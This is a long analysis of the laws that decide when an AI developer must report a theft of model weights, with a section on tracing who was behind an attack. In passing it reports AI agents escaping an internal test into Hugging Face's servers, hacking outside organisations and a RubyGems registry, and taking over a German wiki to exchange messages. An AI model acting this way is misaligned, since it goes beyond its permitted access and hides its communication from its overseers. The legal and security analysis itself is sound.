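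As of January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta had declined, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The five-day deadline therefore covers most of the American companies whose model weights a thief would want, but not some large developers.

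### What the Commission's form asks

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), so a company that fills in the template provides the information listed in that commitment even if it hasn't signed the code.

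Act legal lists nine items to report. Seven belong in the initial report: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause and any patterns found in monitoring, such as earlier near misses, can follow later. The company answers to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know.

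None of the nine items in the initial report requires a company to identify the attacker, though it could mention a suspect when describing the chain of events. This suits the first week after a theft, when a company that names a suspect is often wrong.

The question about cause fits a theft less well. It covers the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any failure or circumvention of safety measures. These details are relevant when a chatbot has helped someone make a weapon. But a thief who copies a file from storage needs no model outputs, so the developer would have to leave much of the item blank and describe the stolen password elsewhere. The form was evidently designed for incidents that a model causes, even though the code's deadlines also cover attacks on a model.

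After the initial report, the code requires an update every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of that. Act legal points out that the form has no clear field for marking a report as initial, update or final. It also isn't obvious when a theft of weights is resolved, because the company can fix the vulnerability within hours but can't make the thief delete the copy.

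Under the code's recitals, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the firm act legal says the Commission has given the same assurance. The firm compares this with European data-breach law, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The assurance stops the AI Office from treating a report in itself as a confession, but it doesn't promise immunity. A candid account of how an attacker used a contractor's password to reach the weights is still good evidence on whether the company protected them adequately.

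The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), the draft form for high-risk systems, lets a provider close a case by explaining why the incident was not reportable after all. Act legal's list for systemic-risk models has no such option, although one would help a developer who is unsure whether theft is reportable.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

A company's newest model is often the one most worth stealing, and it may exist only inside the company for months. If the Act doesn't apply before release, it doesn't cover the theft of such a model. The public argument about this began with the Hugging Face breach, rather than with a theft.

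Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, shows how the Act's definitions reinforce this exemption. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. A developer can therefore argue that until then it isn't the model's provider and has nothing to report about it.

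In August, Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test internal. Küsters considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators also cover test flights. Küsters asks the Commission to close the gap through the code, guidance or a dedicated reporting channel.

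Opponents point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by MLex (2026), says the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This is a persuasive policy argument but a weaker legal one, because the Act describes real-world testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data on how a system performs, and OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

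A better argument is that a model can be on the market before the public can use it. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. The Act's recitals offer some support to both sides, since they say that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the obligations should not cover models still used for research before release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty".

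In October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) took a position between these two in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This distinction is plausible because Faegre Drinker identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already released. If so, OpenAI was the provider, in the full legal sense, of at least one of the attacking models. The next escape may involve only unreleased models, and the duty to report would then depend on how broadly the Commission can interpret market placement. Even the July case was close, because OpenAI's own account, which Andrš quotes, attributes the broadest confirmed role in the breach to an internal research model.

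An ordinary theft of unreleased weights is harder to bring within the Act than an escape. If the model was in storage when the thief copied it, it was not operating in the real world. The developer would have a weaker case that the Act does not apply if its staff already used the model every day to write the company's software, because the Commission may treat that kind of internal use as placing the model on the market. A signatory to the code has less room to argue that an unreleased model is not covered, because the code's recitals call for appropriate measures throughout a model's life, including development before release.

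### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the theft of an older model might still fall within a grace period.

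The Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine a provider that refuses. The Future of Life Institute's overview also lists recalls among the Commission's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose and that it cannot keep a model off the European market, but the second claim seems too strong. He has better grounds for doubting that withdrawal would work in practice, since a withdrawn model may remain available on the internet, and a stolen one almost certainly will.

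So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. By late November it had asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk's newsletter.

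Companies' filings show how they understand the duty to report. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. This doesn't prove that the law required it to, because a company under public scrutiny has good reason to report to be safe. OpenAI sent no formal report on another case, in which outside researchers said its agents had tried to exploit a flaw in the software registry RubyGems. The company said it could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

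The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported a further case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed that it had. Both outlets connect the case with the same Commission warning that reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one of them may have attached the warning to the wrong incident. Either way, TNW is right that it isn't clear any deadline applies when nobody has stolen anything or suffered measurable harm.

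Reporting an incident also doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The AI Office can demand more information, but it depends heavily on what the company finds and chooses to report.

### The invented theft under the AI Act

Suppose first that the developer has signed the Safety and Security chapter, and that it learns at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027 that someone has copied the weights of a model on the European market. This is a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, and the code expressly lists stolen weights. The initial report is due by Saturday 6 February, and the company would be unwise to count on extra time for the weekend.

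The company can complete all seven items that week. It can report the harm as "none known", trace the chain of events from a contractor's credentials to rented servers in three countries, and list what its security team has done so far. It doesn't have to name the foreign group it suspects. When evidence on day 10 points to a former contractor instead, the company can include that in its next update, which is due by 6 March if it filed the first report on the last permitted day. If it treats the incident as resolved on 15 March, the final report, with the root cause, is due by 14 May.

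Suppose the same company never signed. It must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but by 1 February the theft has led to none of the four harms, unless the lost value of the weights counts as serious harm to property. The better view is that the company has no duty to report the theft. It does have a duty to protect the weights adequately, and the AI Office can demand an explanation if it hears of the theft from someone else. Submitting a short voluntary report would probably be easier for the company than responding to that demand.

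Signing the code matters less once someone is hurt. Suppose the hospital attacked with the stolen model on 20 March is in the EU, and the patient's injuries are serious. Both versions of the company learn of the attack on 22 March, and both have a serious incident, because the theft led at least indirectly to the injuries. The signatory has until 6 April to report it, or until 1 April if the patient dies. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure would apply only if the disruption was irreversible, which is unlikely if the hospital got its systems running again. The company that didn't sign has no fixed deadline but must report without undue delay. It would struggle to defend taking longer than the code allows. It would also have to explain a theft that the AI Office might be hearing about for the first time, seven weeks late.

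## Checking general cybersecurity and data-breach laws

Most companies that report a cyberattack do so under laws that don't mention AI. These laws protect investors, personal data, or services such as hospitals and banks. Like any other company, an AI developer has to check them after an attack. They often don't cover a theft of weights, because the copied file may contain no personal data and the theft may not disrupt any service. But a few apply when a company loses valuable secrets. For the developer in the invented example, the most important are the US rule on informing investors and, if the developer counts as a cloud provider, the EU's NIS2 Directive.

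### The US rule for critical infrastructure

CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, would cover a theft of weights better than any of the state AI laws, but its reporting duty has not yet started. Congress left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the final text is not public and nobody outside government knows how much CISA changed. Companies can therefore plan only from the 2024 proposal.

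The proposal applies to organisations in a critical infrastructure sector that are too big to count as small businesses, and to smaller ones that meet other criteria. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer would very probably have to report. A small one might too, for example if it knowingly supplies software to the federal government. It is less certain whether platforms that host other people's code and models would have to report. In February 2026 CISA invited suggestions for criteria on code repositories, according to another Wiley alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

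Under the proposal, these organisations would report any "substantial cyber incident", meaning one that leads to at least one of four impacts:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services
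- unauthorised access to its systems, or to nonpublic information in them, through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or service manager, or the supply chain

The theft of model weights would most naturally count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. CISA says that "substantial" depends on factors such as the type and volume of data, and that any "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify. The data doesn't have to be personal, and nobody has to be hurt. One of CISA's examples is someone deliberately copying sensitive data to a flash drive or an online storage account without permission. Copying a frontier model to rented servers is very similar.

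An incident with any of the first three impacts would count "regardless of cause", even if the attacker came in through a supplier or used a known software flaw. Access through a third party is the exception, because there the route decides whether the company has to report. Suppose an intruder looks around a developer's storage and leaves before causing a substantial loss. The developer would have to report this if the intruder got in through a hacked cloud company, but not if they used a flaw in the developer's own code. CISA's justification is that supply-chain attacks can do serious national damage even when each victim suffers little.

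"Regardless of cause" is also limited, because a cyber incident must happen "without lawful authority". The proposal excludes lawful government activity and anything done in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as a commissioned security test. A company that doesn't yet know the cause must report if it reasonably believes that the incident may have been unauthorised. The developer in the example would therefore have to report while it still suspected a foreign group. Learning about the former contractor on day 10 would not change that duty, since the contractor had no right to the weights either.

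An employee who publishes the weights by mistake is a harder case. The company never approved the publication, but "without lawful authority" oddly describes a mistake by someone whose job was to handle the file. The exclusion covers CISA's example of an innocent accident, in which a contractor misconfigures a device and causes an outage.

The exclusion for requested tests could cause trouble with AI agents. CISA interprets it to cover a test that a cloud company authorises on its own systems, even if the test accidentally knocks out customers' systems too. If the rule had been in force in July 2026, someone might have argued that the exclusion also covered the Hugging Face breach, which began as a test inside OpenAI. The argument would probably have failed, because the models broke into systems that nobody had asked them to test.

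CIRCIA also requires an actual impact. An attack that a firewall stops doesn't count, and neither does a stolen password that the company cancels before anyone uses it. Distillation probably falls outside the proposal, since the rival receives only answers that the provider's system was built to give. CISA's separate definition of a "cybersecurity threat" supports this reading because it leaves out actions that merely violate consumer terms of service.

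In its 72-hour report, the company would have to identify each actor it reasonably believes responsible, as far as it has that information. It would also have to supplement the report promptly if it learned something substantially new, and report any ransom payment within 24 hours of paying.

The rule will probably take effect too late to cover the invented theft. White House review can take up to 90 days, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), so it could last until 30 December. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so a rule published then would take effect at the end of February or later. Fein and colleagues don't expect the requirements to change substantially, although companies have complained that the proposal would flood CISA with minor reports. Until the rule takes effect, the developer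 can report voluntarily. Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect such reports from disclosure, and that CISA's new web form includes a question on whether an insider was involved.

### Telling investors and keeping promises to customers

Securities law gives the developer its clearest duty in the United States. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the company to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. US companies do this on Form 8-K. As SIFMA, a securities industry group, and others point out in their *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), foreign companies with US listings make similar disclosures on Form 6-K.

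The four business days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, so a company could be tempted to postpone deciding. The SEC's rule therefore requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. If the developer spends two days investigating and decides on Wednesday 3 February, its filing is due on Tuesday 9 February.

An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a current model should usually meet that test at a company that sells little else, because whoever has the copy could offer the same product without paying for the training. The company might argue that the theft wasn't material because the model was about to be replaced, or because the thief can't afford the hardware to run it at scale. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or shopping could honestly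 conclude that its investors wouldn't care. The same theft might therefore be reportable at one company and not at another, although the public would face the same danger. A developer with no listed shares or other securities that bring it under the rule doesn't have to file this report.

The source of the breach hardly matters here. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that puts those systems or the information in them at risk. When it adopted this definition in 2023, the SEC explained that accidentally exposing data can count. The company doesn't have to name an attacker and can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. The US Attorney General can also postpone publication if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety, which is a realistic possibility when the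 company suspects that a foreign group has a frontier model.

This rule may not last. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses to a petition to rescind the disclosure requirements on both forms, but Merken and Scarcella described the four-day rule as current law in September 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a less direct way to act against companies that conceal security weaknesses, through its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that advertised strict protection for its weights could therefore face FTC action if the protection turned out to be poor. In 2026 the commission was using its consumer-protection powers to investigate AI developers, but these powers don't specify which incidents a company must report or when.

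### When an attack exposes personal data

All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some also require them to notify regulators. No comprehensive federal law does this, although Merken and Scarcella note that federal laws impose similar duties on some healthcare and financial companies.

California's statute is fairly typical. It applies when someone acquires computerised data without authorisation and so compromises personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical details, or an email address with its password. Since January 2026, a business has generally had 30 days from discovering the breach to notify the people affected. The statute's definition of personal information does not cover model weights. A company could therefore have to notify customers in dozens of states if an attacker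 took its chatbot users' login details, but not if the attacker took only the model.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, because it treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data. Its definition of a breach includes "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration and disclosure. An engineer who emails a file of customer conversations to the wrong address has caused a personal data breach, just as a hacker would have. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant forward someone's inbox also causes one. The company responsible for the data must notify the national data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

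The GDPR can apply to a theft of model weights if the weights contain personal data. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and someone with a copy of the weights can spend months trying to extract it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

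The developer could reply that anything a thief might extract was already on public web pages, so the risk to people is low. This is reasonable for a model trained mostly on the public web, but not for one fine-tuned on hospital records. Three days is also very little time to test a frontier model for memorised data. A company that hasn't tested its model before a theft will have trouble showing that it had no duty to report.

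### European laws on cybersecurity

NIS2 is the EU's main law on the security of networks and information systems. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, from energy to digital infrastructure. AI developers aren't on the list, but cloud computing services are, and under the directive's explanatory text these include software sold as an online service. A company that sells access to a hosted model may well qualify. It could object that the directive defines a cloud service as one that gives access to a pool of shared computing resources, while its own customers buy answers. That objection is stronger for a small developer that rents all its machines.

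The classification matters a great deal for stolen weights. NIS2 requires a report of any "significant" incident, which generally means one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A 2024 Commission regulation gives more exact criteria for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. One is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Another is the actual or potential exfiltration of the company's trade secrets.

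EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a hosted model normally meet this definition unless the developer has published them. The rule for cloud companies also covers incidents that could cause exfiltration, so a theft that staff interrupt halfway may be reportable. No other general law in Europe or the United States fits a theft of weights so well.

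The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, the company indicates whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but it doesn't have to name a culprit. It must also report accidents that have the same effects.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, including the remote processing they need to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The first two deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours. A coding assistant that customers install on their computers counts as a product, but a model they can reach only through a website generally doesn't. Copying weights out of storage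 would therefore rarely be reportable under the Act. If an attacker used the same access to put malicious code into the assistant's next update, the manufacturer would clearly have to report it.

The two triggers treat the source of an attack differently. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. An AI agent trying to pass a test may not count as a malicious actor, even if it exploits the flaw exactly as a criminal would. The definition of a severe incident doesn't require a malicious actor, so a manufacturer that was unsure about the agent could look at the effect on its product instead.

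The EU also has the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. An AI developer isn't normally a financial firm, so DORA matters mainly for its customers.

There is still no single portal for all of these reports. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own platform, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider one in its Digital Omnibus, for reports under NIS2, DORA, GDPR and some other laws, but not the AI Act. The same proposal would limit GDPR notifications to high-risk breaches and allow 96 hours for them. It would give ENISA 18 months after the law takes effect to get the portal working, so the developer can't count on it in February 2027. In the United States, CIRCIA allows a company to skip its report to CISA if it sends a substantially similar one to another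 federal agency, but Fein and colleagues point out that CISA's proposal didn't identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

### India and China

India is unusual in naming attacks on AI systems in a general cybersecurity rule. The reportable incidents listed in the April 2022 directions from CERT-In, the national computer emergency response agency, include attacks and malicious or suspicious activities that affect systems, servers, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. According to CERT-In's FAQs, the directions also apply to foreign companies that serve users in India.

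Read literally, the entry would cover a single suspicious login to a server that runs a chatbot. CERT-In's answers narrow the six-hour deadline to more serious events, but these include data breaches and data leaks, so the deadline would still apply to a theft of weights. The AI entry covers attacks and suspicious activity, so if an employee published the weights by mistake, the relevant entry would be the separate one for data leaks, which doesn't mention malice.

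China's Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to companies that build or operate networks in China or provide services through them. Their definition of an incident expressly includes human causes, network attacks, software and hardware faults, and natural disasters, which makes it one of the most source-neutral in any of these laws. Ordinary network operators have four hours to report an incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

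These short deadlines apply only to incidents that reach the second-lowest of four levels of severity. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes more than 5 million yuan in direct economic loss. The loss or theft of important data can also qualify if it seriously threatens national security or social stability. A Chinese developer whose best model was stolen would have to decide whether the copying of a file counts as a direct economic loss, which is much like deciding whether it counts as "harm to property" under the EU's AI Act. The authorities might well treat a leading model as important data, and with four hours to decide, most companies would presumably report.

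If the cause is still unclear when the report is due, the company can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. An American developer with no network or service in China would not have to report anything under the measures.

### What a business customer has to report

A company that uses another company's model has its own reporting duties when the provider is breached, and they depend on how the breach affects the company using the model. Suppose a European bank uses the hypothetical developer's model to answer account holders' questions. If the thief took only the weights, the bank's service still works and its data is safe, so it has nothing to report. Unless its contract says otherwise, the bank may first learn of the theft from news reports.

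If the thief also took the bank's stored conversations, the developer must tell the bank without undue delay, because the GDPR treats the bank as the company responsible for the data and the developer as its processor. The bank then has 72 hours to notify its data-protection authority. US state laws are similar. In California, a business that holds data for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner notifies the people affected.

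DORA may also apply. The bank must notify its financial regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An incident is major only if it affects critical services and either involves successful malicious access that could lead to a loss of data or passes two of several other thresholds, such as the number of clients affected or the length of the outage. The chatbot on a bank's help page is unlikely to support a critical service, but a model that screens payments for fraud might.

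The proposed CIRCIA rule also puts the duty to report on whoever suffers the impact. CISA gives the example of a hospital that can't operate because ransomware hit its medical-records software supplier. The hospital must report, but the supplier must report only if the rule covers it and it suffers a reportable impact itself. Damage to its customers could count as such an impact if it seriously disrupted the supplier's own business. A hospital that depended on a hosted model to sort emergency patients would be in the same position if an attack took the model offline.

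The fourth impact in the proposal was written for customers, but it may not cover conversation logs that exist only on the AI provider's servers. It applies to unauthorised access to a customer's own information system and the nonpublic information "contained therein", and those logs may not be in the customer's system. A tampered update is more clearly covered, because CISA's examples include access to business systems through a tampered software update, even if no data is known to have left. A poisoned model that gave an attacker a way into customers' networks would fit this example, but one that only gave worse answers would have to qualify under another impact.

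In nearly all of these cases, the customer depends on the provider to tell it what happened. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notice in their vendor contracts. It would make sense for AI service contracts to specifically mention stolen weights and altered models, since a clause about "customer data" would cover neither.

### The general laws applied to the invented theft

The table assumes, as before, that the developer discovers the theft at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027. The example doesn't mention customers in India or operations in China, so the answers for those countries are conditional.

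| Law | Trigger | Clock | Does the cause matter? | Invented theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Substantial loss of confidentiality, or another listed impact | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Only for access through a third party, if the act was unauthorised | Would be due at 09:00 on 4 February, but the rule will probably not be in force |
| SEC rule | Incident material to investors | 4 business days from deciding that it is material | No, if unauthorised; accidents can count | Probably reportable; due 9 February if the company decides on 3 February |
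| US state breach laws | Exposure of listed personal information | Varies; generally 30 days in California | Usually requires unauthorised access or acquisition | Not reportable |
| NIS2 | Significant incident, including theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | No | Reportable if the developer is a cloud provider; due at 09:00 on 2 February and 09:00 on 4 February |
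| DORA | Major incident at a financial firm | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 hours from awareness | Malicious access makes an incident easier to classify as major | Not reportable by the developer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Only for vulnerabilities, which need a malicious actor | Probably not reportable |
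| GDPR | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | No; accidents count | Not reportable unless a thief could extract personal data from the weights |
| India's CERT-In directions | Listed incident, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours from noticing | Attacks and suspicious activity for the AI entry; leaks have their own entry | Due at 15:00 on 1 February if the developer serves users in India |
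| China's reporting measures | Incident at or above the second-lowest severity level | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No | Not reportable without a network or service in China |

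## Tracing where an attack on a hosted model came from

Few of these laws require a company to name its attacker, but the police need a suspect, and the company has to work out whether the attacker still has a working password. In the invented theft, the developer suspects a foreign group for more than a week before the evidence points to a former contractor. This kind of mistake is easy to make because attribution involves several questions, and investigators can take the answer to an easy one for the answer to a harder one.

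### From a machine to a state

An investigator can try to identify the machine that sent the hostile traffic, the account that controlled the machine, the person using the account, the organisation that person worked for, and any state behind the organisation. The investigator can be right at one step and still be wrong at the next.

The machines used in an attack are usually easy to identify. In the invented theft, the developer's logs show that the weights went through three rented servers. But a log records only the last machine on a route, so the thief may have controlled those servers from a laptop at home or from a fourth server elsewhere. People also choose rented servers for their price and availability, so the servers' countries reveal very little about the thief.

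The developer has to ask the hosting companies who rented the servers, and they will probably want a court order first. The name and card number they then provide may be false. The developer knows which of its own accounts the thief used, because the credentials belonged to a contractor.

Identifying the account used in an attack doesn't necessarily identify the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes suspected extortionists who stole AI access keys during their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anyone who looked only at the key would have blamed the customer it belonged to.

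Identifying the person who carried out an attack may not reveal which organisation, if any, was behind it. A former contractor could have copied the model's weights in the hope of selling them later, or because a rival had already paid for them, and the login records would look the same in both cases.

Linking an organisation to a state is the hardest step. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) describes a wave of attacks on several of the largest US banks. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, researchers disagreed about whether to believe it, and Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran. In 2016, more than three years after the attacks made headlines, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two private companies and, according to the indictment, acted on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A state can also knowingly allow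 an attack it did not order, and accusing it of that requires different evidence.

AI agents complicate this sequence because there may be no person in the middle. Nobody told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, so an investigator looking for a human attacker would have found no one. The useful questions were which model had broken in and which company was running it. If anyone could have downloaded the model's weights, identifying the model would not have revealed who was running it.

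Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. Investigators ask how the attack was done (tactical), what kind of operation it belonged to (operational), and who was responsible and why (strategic). Rid and Buchanan reject the common view that attribution is a technical problem which investigators either solve or fail to solve. They write that "attribution is what states make of it", because the result depends on the time, skill and political will that a government invests as well as on the traces an attacker leaves.

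This view is encouraging for a large government, but a company can't listen in on a suspect's phone calls or compel a foreign hosting firm to hand over records. It may reach a confident answer on the tactical level within days but never reach one on the strategic level.

### How investigators state their confidence

US intelligence agencies distinguish between how likely a judgement is to be true and how much confidence analysts have in it. Under the agencies' common standard, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Confidence depends on how good the sources are and how well they agree. An analyst could consider it likely that a foreign group stole the weights but have low confidence in that estimate, because it rests on one server's address and the next log file could overturn it.

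Private companies have no shared scale for stating how confident they are in an attribution, so their wording needs careful reading. In its September report, Anthropic calls several groups "suspected" state-sponsored actors. For one operation run partly by a Russian speaker, Anthropic writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. This is a fairly weak claim, because the same evidence could also be consistent with other culprits, and the earlier public reports could be wrong.

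It is better to give a separate level of confidence for each step. On the third day of the invented theft, the developer could honestly write that the weights almost certainly went through the three servers, that the thief almost certainly used the contractor's credentials, and that it suspected a foreign group, but with low confidence. A reader would then know which parts were safe to act on, which they couldn't tell from "We believe a foreign group attacked us."

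### Why the evidence is scattered

The provider of a hosted model often holds only part of the record needed to trace an attack, whereas a company that finds an intruder in its own office network can mostly search its own logs. The provider can see the prompts, the answers, and the account and IP address behind each request. If the customer bought access through a cloud platform, the platform knows who pays the bill. Many people log in through an outside identity provider such as Google, which records the device and the time. The payment firm can check whether a cardholder has reported the card stolen. A reseller may be the only party that knows its customers' names, though some resellers avoid learning them.

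Attackers take advantage of these divisions. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026, describes resellers that automatically obscure information about their users, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests from places where the American companies don't sell access. The agencies say some Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. A whole office may therefore be using a single account, though an operation may also use thousands of them.

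Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

Hostile queries can also look ordinary. In a distillation attack, the attacker wants good answers to sensible questions, as any customer does. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That prompt looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A legitimate business that sorts insurance claims also sends the same prompt thousands of times a day with small changes, so a detector based on repetition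 alone would flag many honest customers.

People sometimes don't know which model is answering their prompts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers sent their own customers' prompts to Claude through fake accounts and passed off the replies as their own. If this is right, some of the prompts in Anthropic's logs came from people who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot, and tracing those prompts to their writers would identify victims rather than the attackers.

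The three agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. The advice is sensible, but the companies are competitors, the records contain customers' private conversations, and a reseller that profits from the traffic has little reason to help.

### The signals and the errors they invite

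Investigators usually start with network addresses. If two hundred accounts send requests from the same few addresses, one operator may control them all, or the accounts may belong to unrelated people who use the same privacy service. An investigator who assumes that users are in the same country as the server they connect through may accuse the wrong country.

Payment details are often better evidence, because a fraudster has a limited supply of cards. The typical error is to assume that the payer was also the user. A reseller might use one card to pay for hundreds of unrelated customers, and a stolen card leads back to someone who has never used the service.

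An attacker's working hours can suggest a time zone. A team that starts at nine, stops for lunch and takes national holidays off leaves a recognisable pattern, although a careful attacker can imitate another team's. This evidence is becoming less useful as attackers give more of the work to AI agents, which can run all night.

Investigators also study what attackers write, including nicknames, comments in code and the language of their prompts. All of these are easy to fake, and some are weaker evidence than they seem. One French-speaking operator in Anthropic's September report registered a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes this was just branding for a shop that sold stolen card details.

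Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack needed several kinds of specialist, because few others could pay for the team. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is responsible, since AI models let individuals run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Shared tools are weaker evidence too. Anyone can download an attack framework such as PentAGI, so two attacks that use it may have nothing else in common. The developer in the invented example might well have suspected a foreign group because the theft looked professional.

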